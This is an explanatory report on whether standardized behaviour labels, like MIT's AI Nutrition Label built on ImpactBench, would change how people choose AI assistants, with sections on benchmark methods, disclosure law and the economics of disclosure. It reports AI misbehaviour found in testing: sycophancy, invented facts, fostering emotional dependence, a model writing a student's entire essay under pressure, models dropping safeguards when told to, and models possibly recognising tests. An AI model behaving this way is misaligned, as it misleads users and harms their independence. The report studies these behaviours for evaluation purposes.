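# Whether standardized disclosure labels would change how people choose and use AI assistants

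## What a behaviour label is and how it could work

A behaviour label is a short public summary of how an AI assistant acts towards the people who use it, in the same format for every product. AI assistants are conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and they differ in ways a new user cannot easily see. Some agree with users who are plainly wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Some make up sources and figures, or coax people into relying on them for company. The idea comes from the nutrition panel on packaged food. Supporters of the label hope people would choose assistants better or use them more carefully, and that developers would build better ones.

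The label below is invented. Neither assistant exists, and the numbers serve only as an illustration.

| Behaviour | What counts as a pass | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Keeps to a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one | 88% | 69% |
| Invented facts | Gives no false source, date or figure | 74% | 78% |
| Encouragement of dependence | Does not urge the user to keep chatting or to prefer it to other people | 55% | 81% |

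Each figure is a pass rate, the share of test conversations in which the assistant met the criterion. The conversations come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that is the same for every assistant. Suppose each row has 200 conversations. They are designed to put the assistant under pressure, so Birch's 69% does not mean that it flatters people in 31% of everyday chats. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* gives the same caution about the real AI Nutrition Label.

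Much of what a label implies is not printed on it. The calorie count on a can of soda implies that the calorimeter was accurate, as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has pointed out. Alder's 88% likewise implies that the test conversations cover the situations that matter and that somebody scored them consistently. A label's designers must separately decide who vouches for those claims. NIST's *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* (2022) lists the usual options: the supplier's own declaration, testing by an outside party, or full certification.

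### What it is not

An identity notice is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Alder and Birch would carry the same notice, so it could not help anyone choose between them. Users may also recognise an AI without the notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Afterwards, 98–99% said they had been talking with an AI, whether or not they had seen a notice.

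A mark on AI-generated content concerns the origin of a particular text, picture or video. It may be useful in a news feed, where readers often can't otherwise tell who or what made an item. But Alder's truthful and fabricated answers would bear the same mark. In practice, content marks and identity notices are easily confused. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, used the EU's design for content marks as the identity notice in their experiment.

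Model cards come closer to a behaviour label. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a model card is a developer's technical document on a model, and it typically covers intended uses, performance figures, training data and known limitations. It could well contain the same pass rates as a behaviour label, but cards vary in how much they disclose. Meta's card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, to the half percentage point, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA concluded that such differences frustrate meaningful comparison between models, and that readers often cannot tell whether a developer is withholding information or lacks it. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing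 Generative AI* that model cards are also written for readers with far more technical knowledge than most users have.

The "AI Nutrition Facts" label from the software company Twilio is short and has a uniform layout, but it isn't a behaviour label either, because it describes data practices. It covers what data a model trains on, how long the company keeps user data and with whom it shares them. Alder and Birch could have identical data labels and still treat their users differently.

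### Formats and what each gives up

The table above is a descriptive label, like the US Nutrition Facts panel. It gives all the detail and leaves readers to judge what it means. Someone who has never seen another assistant's score cannot tell whether 74% on invented facts is good. NIST's *Consumer Cybersecurity Labeling for IoT Products* (2021), written for internet-connected household devices, passed over descriptive labels partly for this reason.

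A seal, or binary label, such as Energy Star or USDA Organic, shows only whether a product has met a baseline, so buyers don't have to compare scores. If the baseline for assistants were 70% in every row, neither Alder nor Birch would qualify, though Birch would miss by only one point. At 65%, Birch would get the seal. The result depends on where the scheme's owner sets the baseline, and the seal doesn't show how products on the same side of it differ. Buyers may also conclude that labelled products are good and unlabelled ones bad, which does not follow when the scheme is voluntary, or they may take the seal as a guarantee of safety. NIST took this last concern seriously but cited studies of device labels in which only a small minority of consumers made that mistake. It still recommended a seal, because shoppers have little time or expertise and its own criteria set a single minimum standard.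 Since people tend not to notice an unfamiliar seal, NIST also wanted a public education campaign.

Grades and traffic lights sit between the two. If green starts at 80% and red covers anything below 60%, Alder would show green, amber and red, and Birch amber, amber and green. Colours are quick to read but distort scores near the cut-offs. Birch's 78% gets the same colour as its 69% but a different one from its 81%. Merging the rows into one overall grade distorts more, because the result depends on how the rows are weighted. Birch beats Alder by 76 to 72 on a plain average, but Alder wins by 76 to 74 if flattery counts double. Whoever sets the weights decides which failing is worse, and readers can't see that decision in a single letter grade.

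A warning label marks only bad results. Since 2016, Chile has required black octagons on packaged foods that are high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. A similar rule for assistants, with a 60% threshold, would put "often encourages dependence" on Alder but no warning on Birch, which gave in to a mistaken user in nearly a third of its flattery tests. A developer whose assistant narrowly avoided a warning could not get a better label by improving it further.

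A layered label puts one of these formats in front and the detail behind a link or a scannable code. This suits readers who want different amounts of information, and the online layer can change when the product does. NIST also favoured this arrangement, though it acknowledged that it was unclear how many people would scan the code. If few do, most people will see only the front layer.

### Three routes to an effect

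A label could matter in three ways. People might choose another assistant, as when a parent sees Alder's 55% on dependence and installs Birch. They might also keep their assistant but use it differently. For example, a Birch user who has seen the 69% might stop asking it whether a business plan is any good, or check its answers elsewhere. Both are demand responses, changes in what people choose or do. The third is a supply response, in which the company behind Alder retrains the model after seeing its published score.

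Changes in how people use assistants are easy to overlook because they hardly show up in market figures. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US users about privacy and security. One had learned that other people's ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google results. She kept using ChatGPT, but less often, without signing in and only for generic questions. She was reacting to a leak, not a label, and 21 interviews cannot establish how common such changes are. The chatbot experiment gives firmer evidence that information can change use. All participants talked with the same bot, so none could switch. The identity notice had no notable effect. A fuller notice also quoted the bot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive aim, and it cut the average shift in opinion from 12.6 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people who had read it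 argued back more. This notice was closer to a behaviour label than an identity notice is, but it described only one bot's instructions and did not compare products.

The supply route can operate even when the choice route does not. The best-known demonstration comes from Wisconsin, where an employers' purchasing cooperative published a report in 2001 that rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. Researchers randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) found that nine months later, the publicly rated hospitals were running an average of 3.4 out of seven possible improvement activities in maternity care, compared with 2.5 at hospitals that received a confidential report and 2.0 at those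 that received none. Managers at the publicly rated hospitals expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share.

*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) found no significant change in market share in the year after publication, either away from low-rated hospitals or towards high-rated ones. But of eight publicly rated hospitals with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score after two years, compared with two-thirds of comparable hospitals whose reports were confidential.

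The case has weaknesses. The 24 publicly rated hospitals were those in the cooperative's area, not a random selection, and the group of eight is small. In a second analysis, hospitals with a confidential report improved about as much as the publicly rated ones, and the advantage of publicity reappeared only when the researchers left out one large hospital that had got worse. The setting also differs from the market for AI assistants. More than 85% of local physicians belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, which made it hard for patients to move, whereas an assistant's user can often switch in a minute. None of the hospitals was run for profit, and a commercial developer may weigh its reputation differently.

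Still, the mechanism is plausible well beyond Wisconsin. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) argue that publicity influences providers mainly through their reputations. According to an account they quote of New York's published death rates for heart surgery, patients did not avoid hospitals with high mortality, but hospitals that the state had identified as poor performers began to improve. Hospitals in the middle mostly did not use the data. Bevan and Hamblin adopt four conditions for such pressure from Hibbard's group: the scores must rank providers, reach the public widely, be easy to understand, and be followed by later reports that show whether anything has changed. A label that few people consult may therefore still influence developers, provided that journalists, rivals and the company's own staff can quickly see which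 one ranked last.

Some evidence suggests that the public does respond to published performance information. In *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies and found moderate evidence that public reporting affects both the choice of provider and improvement work. By "moderate" they meant that more than half of the relevant studies showed a significant benefit, so the rating does not indicate how large the benefits were.

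### Why each route needs its own evidence

An experiment that shows labels to users while the assistants stay the same can detect changes in choice and use, but not in supply, because no developer takes part. Stated intentions are weak evidence even of choice, since, as NIST warns, what people say they would buy may differ from what they do buy. Market shares can miss changes in supply. If the company behind Alder retrained its model until the two columns matched, nobody would have a reason to switch, and an analyst who looked only at market shares would conclude that the label had failed.

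Food researchers already treat the routes separately. In *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2025) modelled compulsory labels in England. They took estimates of shoppers' behaviour from a pooled analysis of experiments. For reformulation, meaning changes to the product itself, they used observations of what manufacturers did in Chile after the octagonal labels were introduced. They had no such data for traffic-light labels, so they assumed the same figure. But a label's format may well affect reformulation. In the studies reviewed in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, some reformulation nearly always followed labels that interpret the numbers for the shopper, while the two studies of labels without interpretation found none.

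### How to read the results

Researchers often report results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small. In the chatbot experiment, the fuller notice lowered the shift in opinion by about 6.8 points compared with no notice, a *d* of 0.25. That reduction was half of the bot's influence, but its *d* is modest because people's opinions vary so much. Readers therefore need to see the result in its original units alongside the effect size.

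A confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with a study's data. The 95% interval for those 6.8 points runs from 4.4 to 9.2, so an effect of zero fits the data poorly. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so a badly designed test can still produce a narrow interval around a meaningless number.

A study that finds no clear effect hasn't necessarily shown that the effect is negligible. For reformulation, Evans and colleagues used an estimate from Chile of a 3.9% cut in energy content, with an interval from a 12.5% cut to a 5.0% rise. That interval includes both no change and a large improvement, so the question stays open. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that margin. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their margin at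 3.7 points in either direction. They estimated the effect of the identity notice at 0.06 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.1 (at 90%, the usual level for this test), so they could rule out an effect as large as 3.7 points.

On the hypothetical label, Birch leads Alder by 4 points on invented facts, but with 200 conversations per assistant, the 95% interval runs from about 4 points in Alder's favour to about 12 in Birch's. This result does not establish that Birch is better or that the two are equal. To show that they are within 3 points of each other, testers would need roughly 1,100 conversations with each assistant, even if both scored the same.

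## AI labels and disclosure duties in 2026

Since October 2026, the invented label for Alder and Birch has had a real counterpart. The AI Nutrition Label gives letter grades to ten AI models for how they treat their users. A group led by MIT Media Lab, the University of Southern California, UC Berkeley and the Psychology of Technology Institute publishes it online. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, explain how they built the benchmark behind the grades. Their paper includes this comparison of a model from OpenAI with one from Anthropic:

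| AI Nutrition Label | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall impact** | B- | C+ |
| Avoids factual hallucination | A- | A- |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids sycophancy | B- | B |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids harmful bias and discrimination | B- | B |
| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Avoids financial and legal harm | B- | C |
| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
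| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

The overall grades of B- and C+ represent scores of 0.71 and 0.69, a difference of 0.02. Sonnet has the lower overall grade but the better grade on sycophancy, so it would be the better choice for a parent worried mainly about flattery. MIT Media Lab states that ImpactBench imposes no single weighting and does not name a best model, but an overall grade requires a weighting.

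### From a metric to a grade

ImpactBench consists of 809 metrics. Each is an observable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, with a rule for recognising it. A model passes 460 of the metrics by showing a desirable behaviour and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one. An AI model drafted the metrics from 26 benchmarks, some already in use elsewhere and some submitted by outside researchers and professionals. The project's own experts then revised, merged or removed the drafts.

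For each metric, another model wrote three situations, and the project adapted each one for a teenager aged 13 to 17 and for an adult. Each model therefore had six test conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540 across all ten models.

Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user. It receives a persona, a reason for seeking help, a hidden aim to make the assistant fail, and certain moves to make at set points. In one of the paper's examples, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course, and at the third turn might stress that the enrolment deadline is close. The simulated user adapts its wording to the assistant's replies, but every model faces the same kind of pressure at the same point. A conversation lasts at most six turns.

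GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the behaviour occurred, using the whole conversation and the definition of the behaviour. It is not told whether the metric counts that behaviour as good or bad. A simple program turns each verdict into a pass or a fail, and the pass rates are used to calculate the grades.

The length of the test conversations matters because scoring only the first reply can miss a problem. In one test, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. The first reply was a request for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, the model wrote the thesis, the outline and then the entire essay.

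The judge and the simulated user are both among the ten rated models, and they came second and third on desirable behaviours. If Luna, the judge, is lenient towards answers that resemble its own, its grade will be too high, and rerunning Luna on the same conversations would not reveal the error. The project is also supported by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and rates two Google models, though neither finished in the top half.

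### What the first results show

Across all ten models, assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that the two sets of metrics test different behaviours and may not be equally hard, so the gap does not necessarily mean that models are better at being helpful than at avoiding harm.

For someone choosing an assistant, the differences between models matter more than the averages. The models scored fairly close together on desirable behaviours, from 59.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 75.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. On avoiding harm, the same two models scored 29.8% and 68.4%. The widest gap was in social relationships, which includes behaviours such as encouraging users to isolate themselves. The worst model avoided harm in 17.3% of these tests and the best in 83.3%, a gap wide enough that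 a label could make a real difference to someone's choice.

A label could do much less where every model does badly. In learning and skill development, models avoided harmful behaviours, such as doing a student's work without teaching anything, in only 16.3% of tests. A student who consulted the label would find no good tutor among the ten models, so switching would achieve little. The student might still use the assistant differently because of the grade, or developers might improve it.

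A uniformly bad score can also be a sign of a bad test. One of the 26 benchmarks concerns assistants that intrude on a user's planning. No model passed in any of the 420 conversations across its seven harm metrics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the criteria and the judge's verdicts before attributing this result entirely to the models.

Overall rankings omit some useful differences. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked fourth on avoiding harm in general but first on avoiding emotional dependence, with a pass rate of 59.7%. GLM-5.2 ranked second from last on desirable behaviours but first of the ten models on support for creative work.

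The results for teenagers are mixed too. Models avoided harm 2.7 percentage points more often with simulated teenagers than with adults, but they were 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without using cues that build dependence, such as claims of personal affection. The 20-point gap comes from a single metric with 30 teenage conversations, so it equals six conversations.

### Checks on the scores

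ImpactBench has been checked more than most benchmarks, and the project has published both favorable and unfavorable results. Ten of its own experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts. They agreed in 80.5% of assessments, disagreed in 6.9% and were unsure in the rest. A separate panel of 19 outside experts covered 18 of the 809 metrics. The panel's majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Adjusted for chance, the agreement score is 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement.

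However, the outside experts often disagreed with each other. Four metrics had enough overlapping reviews to measure agreement, which ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Agreement was lowest on scaffolded learning, which means helping users build their own understanding step by step. If experts can't agree on what counts as a pass, an AI judge has no settled answer to match. Learning is also the area with the lowest scores, and the unsettled criterion may be part of the reason.

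The panel's reviewers considered the test conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments. They were uncertain in ten and considered the conversations inadequate in three.

The judge isn't fully consistent either. When it scored the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of them. It was more consistent on harmful behaviours (90%) than on desirable ones (75%).

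These problems matter most for models that are close together, and so does the weighting. The main results count every conversation equally, which gives benchmarks with many metrics more influence. On avoiding harm, that puts GPT-5.6 Luna second, Grok 4.6 third and Claude Sonnet 5 fourth. If every benchmark counts equally, the order of the three is exactly reversed:

| Avoiding harm | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
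|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 59.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranks first and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks last under both methods. The benchmark can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one, but the difference between Luna's B- and Sonnet's C+ is too small to base a choice on.

The project also states several limits on what the scores mean. The conversations are stress tests, not samples of everyday use. MIT Media Lab's public page, *AI Nutrition Label*, calls the label a work in progress and warns that scores are "not a prediction for every person or conversation". The researchers could not determine to what extent models recognised that they were being tested. The scores also do not measure what happens to people afterwards, so a model may pass a metric on supporting independence without making its users more independent.

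Perhaps the most important limit of ImpactBench as a basis for a consumer label is that it tests models rather than the products people choose. The tests used the interfaces that developers offer to programmers. An app built on the same model may add its own instructions, a memory of past conversations and extra safeguards. Some products also have special modes for learners or children, which ImpactBench did not test. The app on a child's phone may therefore behave rather differently from the model whose grade a parent looks up.

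### Other public ratings

A company that builds an app on an AI model writes instructions for the model that users normally don't see, and HumaneBench shows how much these can matter. HumaneBench, one of ImpactBench's 26 sources, comes from Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, the group tested 15 models with 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. Many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first. Most became harmful when told to disregard those principles, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure.

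Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, rates AI products rather than their underlying models. In 2025, it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers as high risk, on a scale from minimal to unacceptable. Parents can use a product rating more easily than a model grade, but a single risk level doesn't let them weigh one behaviour against another.

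Other scores are narrower. Built In, a technology news site, describes DarkBench, which measures how likely a model is to use manipulative design tricks. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a series of reports from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. The first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is about chatbots' misplaced confidence.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, runs the AI Energy Score, which rates energy efficiency from one to five stars. The score has the simple, uniform format of a consumer label but doesn't cover how models behave. In July 2024, Singapore's government announced safety guidelines for generative AI under which apps would carry broader labels, like those on medicines, explaining their proper use, their risks and how developers had tested them. At that stage, the government was not proposing to make the labels a legal duty.

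### What the law requires

The main disclosure laws in the EU and California mostly require a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, or a mark on AI-generated content, rather than a standardized label for AI assistants.

| Duty | What people learn | Does it describe the assistant's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice for chatbots | That they are dealing with an AI | No |
| EU AI Act, marks on content | That an AI produced or altered the content | No |
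| California SB 243, notice and reminders | That the companion is an AI and, for minors, that it is time for a break | No |
| California SB 243, suitability notice | That companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Only in general terms, the same for every product |
| California SB 243, crisis protocol and annual report | How the operator responds to suicidal users, and how often it refers them to help | In part |

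The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the European rules. Chatbot providers must tell users at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission wants that exception read narrowly. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. This duty began only on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August. Organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

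A provider could meet all these duties and still offer an assistant that flatters every user. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, but under the accompanying code of practice this documentation goes to the authorities and to companies that build on the models. It isn't in a form that would help someone choose between two chatbots.

California's law goes further, but it covers fewer products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes several types of bots, including those used only for customer service or productivity. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

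Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking with an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always give this notice and repeat it at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. An operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must publish the details of that protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

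From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. This is the closest the law comes to a behaviour label, but the only figure in the report is the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service. A chatbot will probably make more referrals if it has more users or is better at recognising distress. A high number could therefore be a good or bad sign, and nobody could use it to rank two chatbots.

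New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to remind users at regular intervals that they are not talking with a human. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Lawmakers have started to move beyond notices. JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* says early state laws focused largely on telling people when they were dealing with a machine, and describes SB 243's safety and reporting duties as a new phase. California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's (2026) *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Session limits change what the product does even for users who don't read notices.

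### More disclosure or firmer duties?

Supporters of behaviour labels expect journalists, regulators and lawmakers to use them, as well as consumers. In *Reading the Label on AI*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) imagines a parent checking the label before choosing a homework helper, but also expects journalists and regulators to trace a grade back to the conversations behind it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that regulators often depend on AI companies' own assessments, and an independent benchmark would give them something to compare those with. The investor Vinod Khosla makes a similar argument in an endorsement on the project's home page: "Without a nutrition label, we can't make intelligent legislative choices." On this view, a label is useful even if few consumers look at it, because it shows lawmakers which problems are common and which developers have already reduced them.

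The argument for direct duties is that disclosure does little for the people most at risk. A teenager who depends on a chatbot, or someone in a suicidal crisis, is unlikely to compare that chatbot's grades with a competitor's. Identity notices don't help them much either, since most people who talk with a chatbot already know what it is. A duty of care legally requires the company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and targeted safeguards require it to address specific dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists SB 243's crisis protocols and protections for minors separately from its disclosure rules. The protocols and protections could help someone who never reads a notice.

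Duties work best when a breach is easy to recognise. An inspector can check whether a chatbot has a crisis protocol or whether a reminder appears after three hours. A rule against discouraging independent thought would be much harder to write, because the experts on ImpactBench's panel agreed little about scaffolded learning. Companies fined under such a rule would soon dispute the measure. People also want different things from an assistant. A student may want one that refuses to write the essay, while an office worker may want one that writes a routine report for them. Labels suit these differences better than a single rule, provided that the score describes the behaviour accurately.

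So it is reasonable to use duties for severe harms and labels for matters of degree. The two can also support each other. SB 243 already requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. If California also asked operators to report the share of conversations involving suicidal ideation in which the chatbot referred the user to help, the Office of Suicide Prevention could compare operators, and the public would have at least one officially reported measure of how a chatbot behaves.

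## What theory predicts about disclosure

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that behaviour labels need to be required by law. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions sellers will voluntarily disclose the quality of their goods, because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. If those conditions held for AI assistants, every developer except the one with the worst assistant would have something to gain by publishing its scores.

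### Why silence should count against a seller

In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box of apples and may not lie about how many it contains. The buyer can see that the box has room for up to 100. If the seller says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. This holds even for a monopolist, because the buyer's suspicion, not competition, pushes the seller to disclose.

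The same reasoning works with four assistants. Alder and Birch keep their flattery pass rates of 88% and 69%, and two more invented assistants, Cedar and Dogwood, score 45% and 30%. Users know the four scores but not which assistant has which. Each developer knows its own score, can publish it for free and cannot lie about it.

| Assistants still silent | What users expect of each | Who gains by publishing |
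|---|---|---|
| All four | 58% | Alder (88%) and Birch (69%) |
| Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 48% | Birch (69%) |
| Cedar, Dogwood | 37.5% | Cedar (45%) |
| Dogwood | 30% | Nobody |

Users judge every silent assistant by the average of the silent group. Each time the developer of the best one discloses its score, the average drops, and users underrate the next-best assistant. Even if Dogwood's developer never discloses its score, users will work it out. Economists call this process unravelling.

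Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying is enough. He urged "extreme caution" in applying this to cases where disclosure is costly. He also thought disclosure laws might help when a product, such as a house, can go wrong in so many ways that buyers don't know what to ask. AI assistants are similar, since few new users would think to ask whether a chatbot discourages people from seeing their friends.

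### Where AI assistants depart from the model

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind unravelling and note that several are strong. One of the eight, that disclosure is free, is roughly true of assistants, because ImpactBench needs 4,854 short conversations per model, a small expense for a company that can afford to train one.

Verification is harder. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but Grossman points out that nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its assistant is "honest" or "caring" is similarly hard to check. A pass rate on a public benchmark is easier to verify because outsiders can rerun the test, though their results may differ slightly because ImpactBench's judge isn't fully consistent.

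The model also assumes that every seller knows its own quality. A developer that has never tested its assistant for flattery has no result to disclose, and users can't distinguish it from a developer that is withholding a bad result. A badly written disclosure law could reduce testing further. Dranove and Jin describe models in which sellers who must publish whatever they find choose to investigate less, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. Similarly, a developer that had to publish all its research on emotional dependence might do less of it. A law that specified which tests to run, or left the testing to an outside body, would avoid this problem.

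The least realistic assumption is probably that buyers notice when a seller discloses nothing and assume the worst. According to Dranove and Jin, patients may still believe that their own hospital is above average even though it has published nothing. Before the US required nutrition panels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off their labels. The fattest of these dressings lost sales once the figures appeared, which would not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst.

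Companies can choose not to publish quality information even when cost is not the obstacle. Only about half of American health plans voluntarily published quality scores through the industry's main accrediting body. Some of the others were measured but told the body not to publish the results under their names. Plans that published were better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality, so a customer who assumed that every plan without published scores was bad would often have been wrong.

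Users disagree about what makes an assistant better. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that when buyers' preferences differ, even a firm with a good product may choose not to disclose its quality when disclosure is free, because informing buyers can intensify price competition. This effect is probably weaker for free assistants.

Sometimes every company in an industry has reason to withhold information. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. Learning and skill development may be a similar case for AI. When the leading models get a D- or an F in this area, the developer with the D- has little reason to advertise its lead.

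A second result in Milgrom's paper matters more for the design of a label. If a seller has many facts about a product but the buyer can take in only a few, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A developer free to pick any nine of ImpactBench's metrics could fill a label with its nine best results. Milgrom's buyer isn't misled, because he assumes that the missing results are no better than the worst one shown, but he may learn nothing about the behaviour he cares about. A standardized label takes the choice of metrics away from the developer, which is useful even if every developer is willing to publish something.

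AI companies that choose which benchmarks to report can make their products look better than they are. Dranove and Jin cite a model in which sellers shop around for ratings and publish the ones they like. The published ratings are then too high on average, even if every rater is unbiased.

If a label is voluntary, a less detailed format may attract more developers. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, argues that a simple pass can inform the public better than exact scores when certification is costly. Birch's developer might not pay to publish 69% next to Alder's 88%. With a seal for scores of 60% or more, users would expect 78.5% from either assistant, the average of the two, so Birch would have more reason to take part. This advantage disappears when an outside group tests every model without needing the developers to apply, as ImpactBench can, though it is still unclear whether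 anyone will use the scores.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider, think disclosure mostly won't change what people do. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010; final version 2011), they examined laws that require lenders, doctors, online shops and many others to inform the people they deal with. They concluded that such laws regularly fail and that better drafting cannot fix them.

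One reason is that people often don't want to make the decisions that disclosure is meant to improve. In one study they cite, medical patients' average desire for information was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but their average desire to make the decision was only 33. Similarly, people may be curious about Alder's grades without wanting to spend time comparing assistants.

Another reason is that disclosures accumulate, so one that is manageable alone competes with all the others a person meets that day. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of his book with Schneider, describes a simplified mortgage form that a US regulator developed and tested with good results. At a real closing, that form is one of at least 50 the borrower receives. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker who requires a new notice uses up a little of it without counting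 the loss to the others. A behaviour label would arrive alongside terms of service, a privacy policy and the notice that the user is talking with an AI.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to the usual remedy of simplifying disclosures, because a complex matter cannot be explained simply without losing something important. A single score covers one aspect of a product, but a buyer's satisfaction depends on many, and different people care about different ones. Lawmakers also tend to add to a simple label whenever a new problem makes the news, until it is no longer simple. More detail doesn't necessarily help even experts. In one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, professional horse-race handicappers predicted no better with 40 facts about a race than with five, but they were more confident and less consistent.

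The two also argue that disclosure can do harm. It helps educated people most, because they are better able to use it, and it lets lawmakers feel that they have dealt with a problem. It can also weaken other protections. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term because the seller hid it, and a seller who made the required disclosure can answer that nothing was hidden. If California required companion chatbots to carry a dependence score, a developer might likewise tell a court that users had been warned.

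This is a strong case against adding another page of text for users to accept, but a weaker one against a graded label. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to improve. They also think people want advice more than data, and they speak well of restaurant stars, consumer magazines and customer ratings. An independent letter grade is close to that kind of advice. Most of their examples are also complicated decisions that people make rarely, such as taking out a mortgage or choosing a cancer treatment, whereas a user can try another AI assistant one day and switch back the next.

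### Replies to the critics

In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Lauren Willis agrees that people avoid such choices but attributes this to the choices themselves. She argues that nobody wants to pick among 30 prescription drug plans for medical needs they can't foresee, with or without disclosures. If she is right, a label will neither discourage people from choosing an assistant nor make them want to choose one. A parent comparing ten models with nine grades each would still face 90 grades. A good default setting on a child's account might help more than a label.

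Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of what people and firms already do. Users must see it when they are deciding, in a form that fits how they decide, and firms must be able to see how users respond and have reason to act on it. The restaurant grade passes this test because it hangs in the window, where diners decide whether to go in. For assistants, the equivalent would be a grade in the app store or in the menu where users select a model, and a score that the firm's managers review before each release. A separate website for the grades would fit neither routine, because people would have to remember to visit it.

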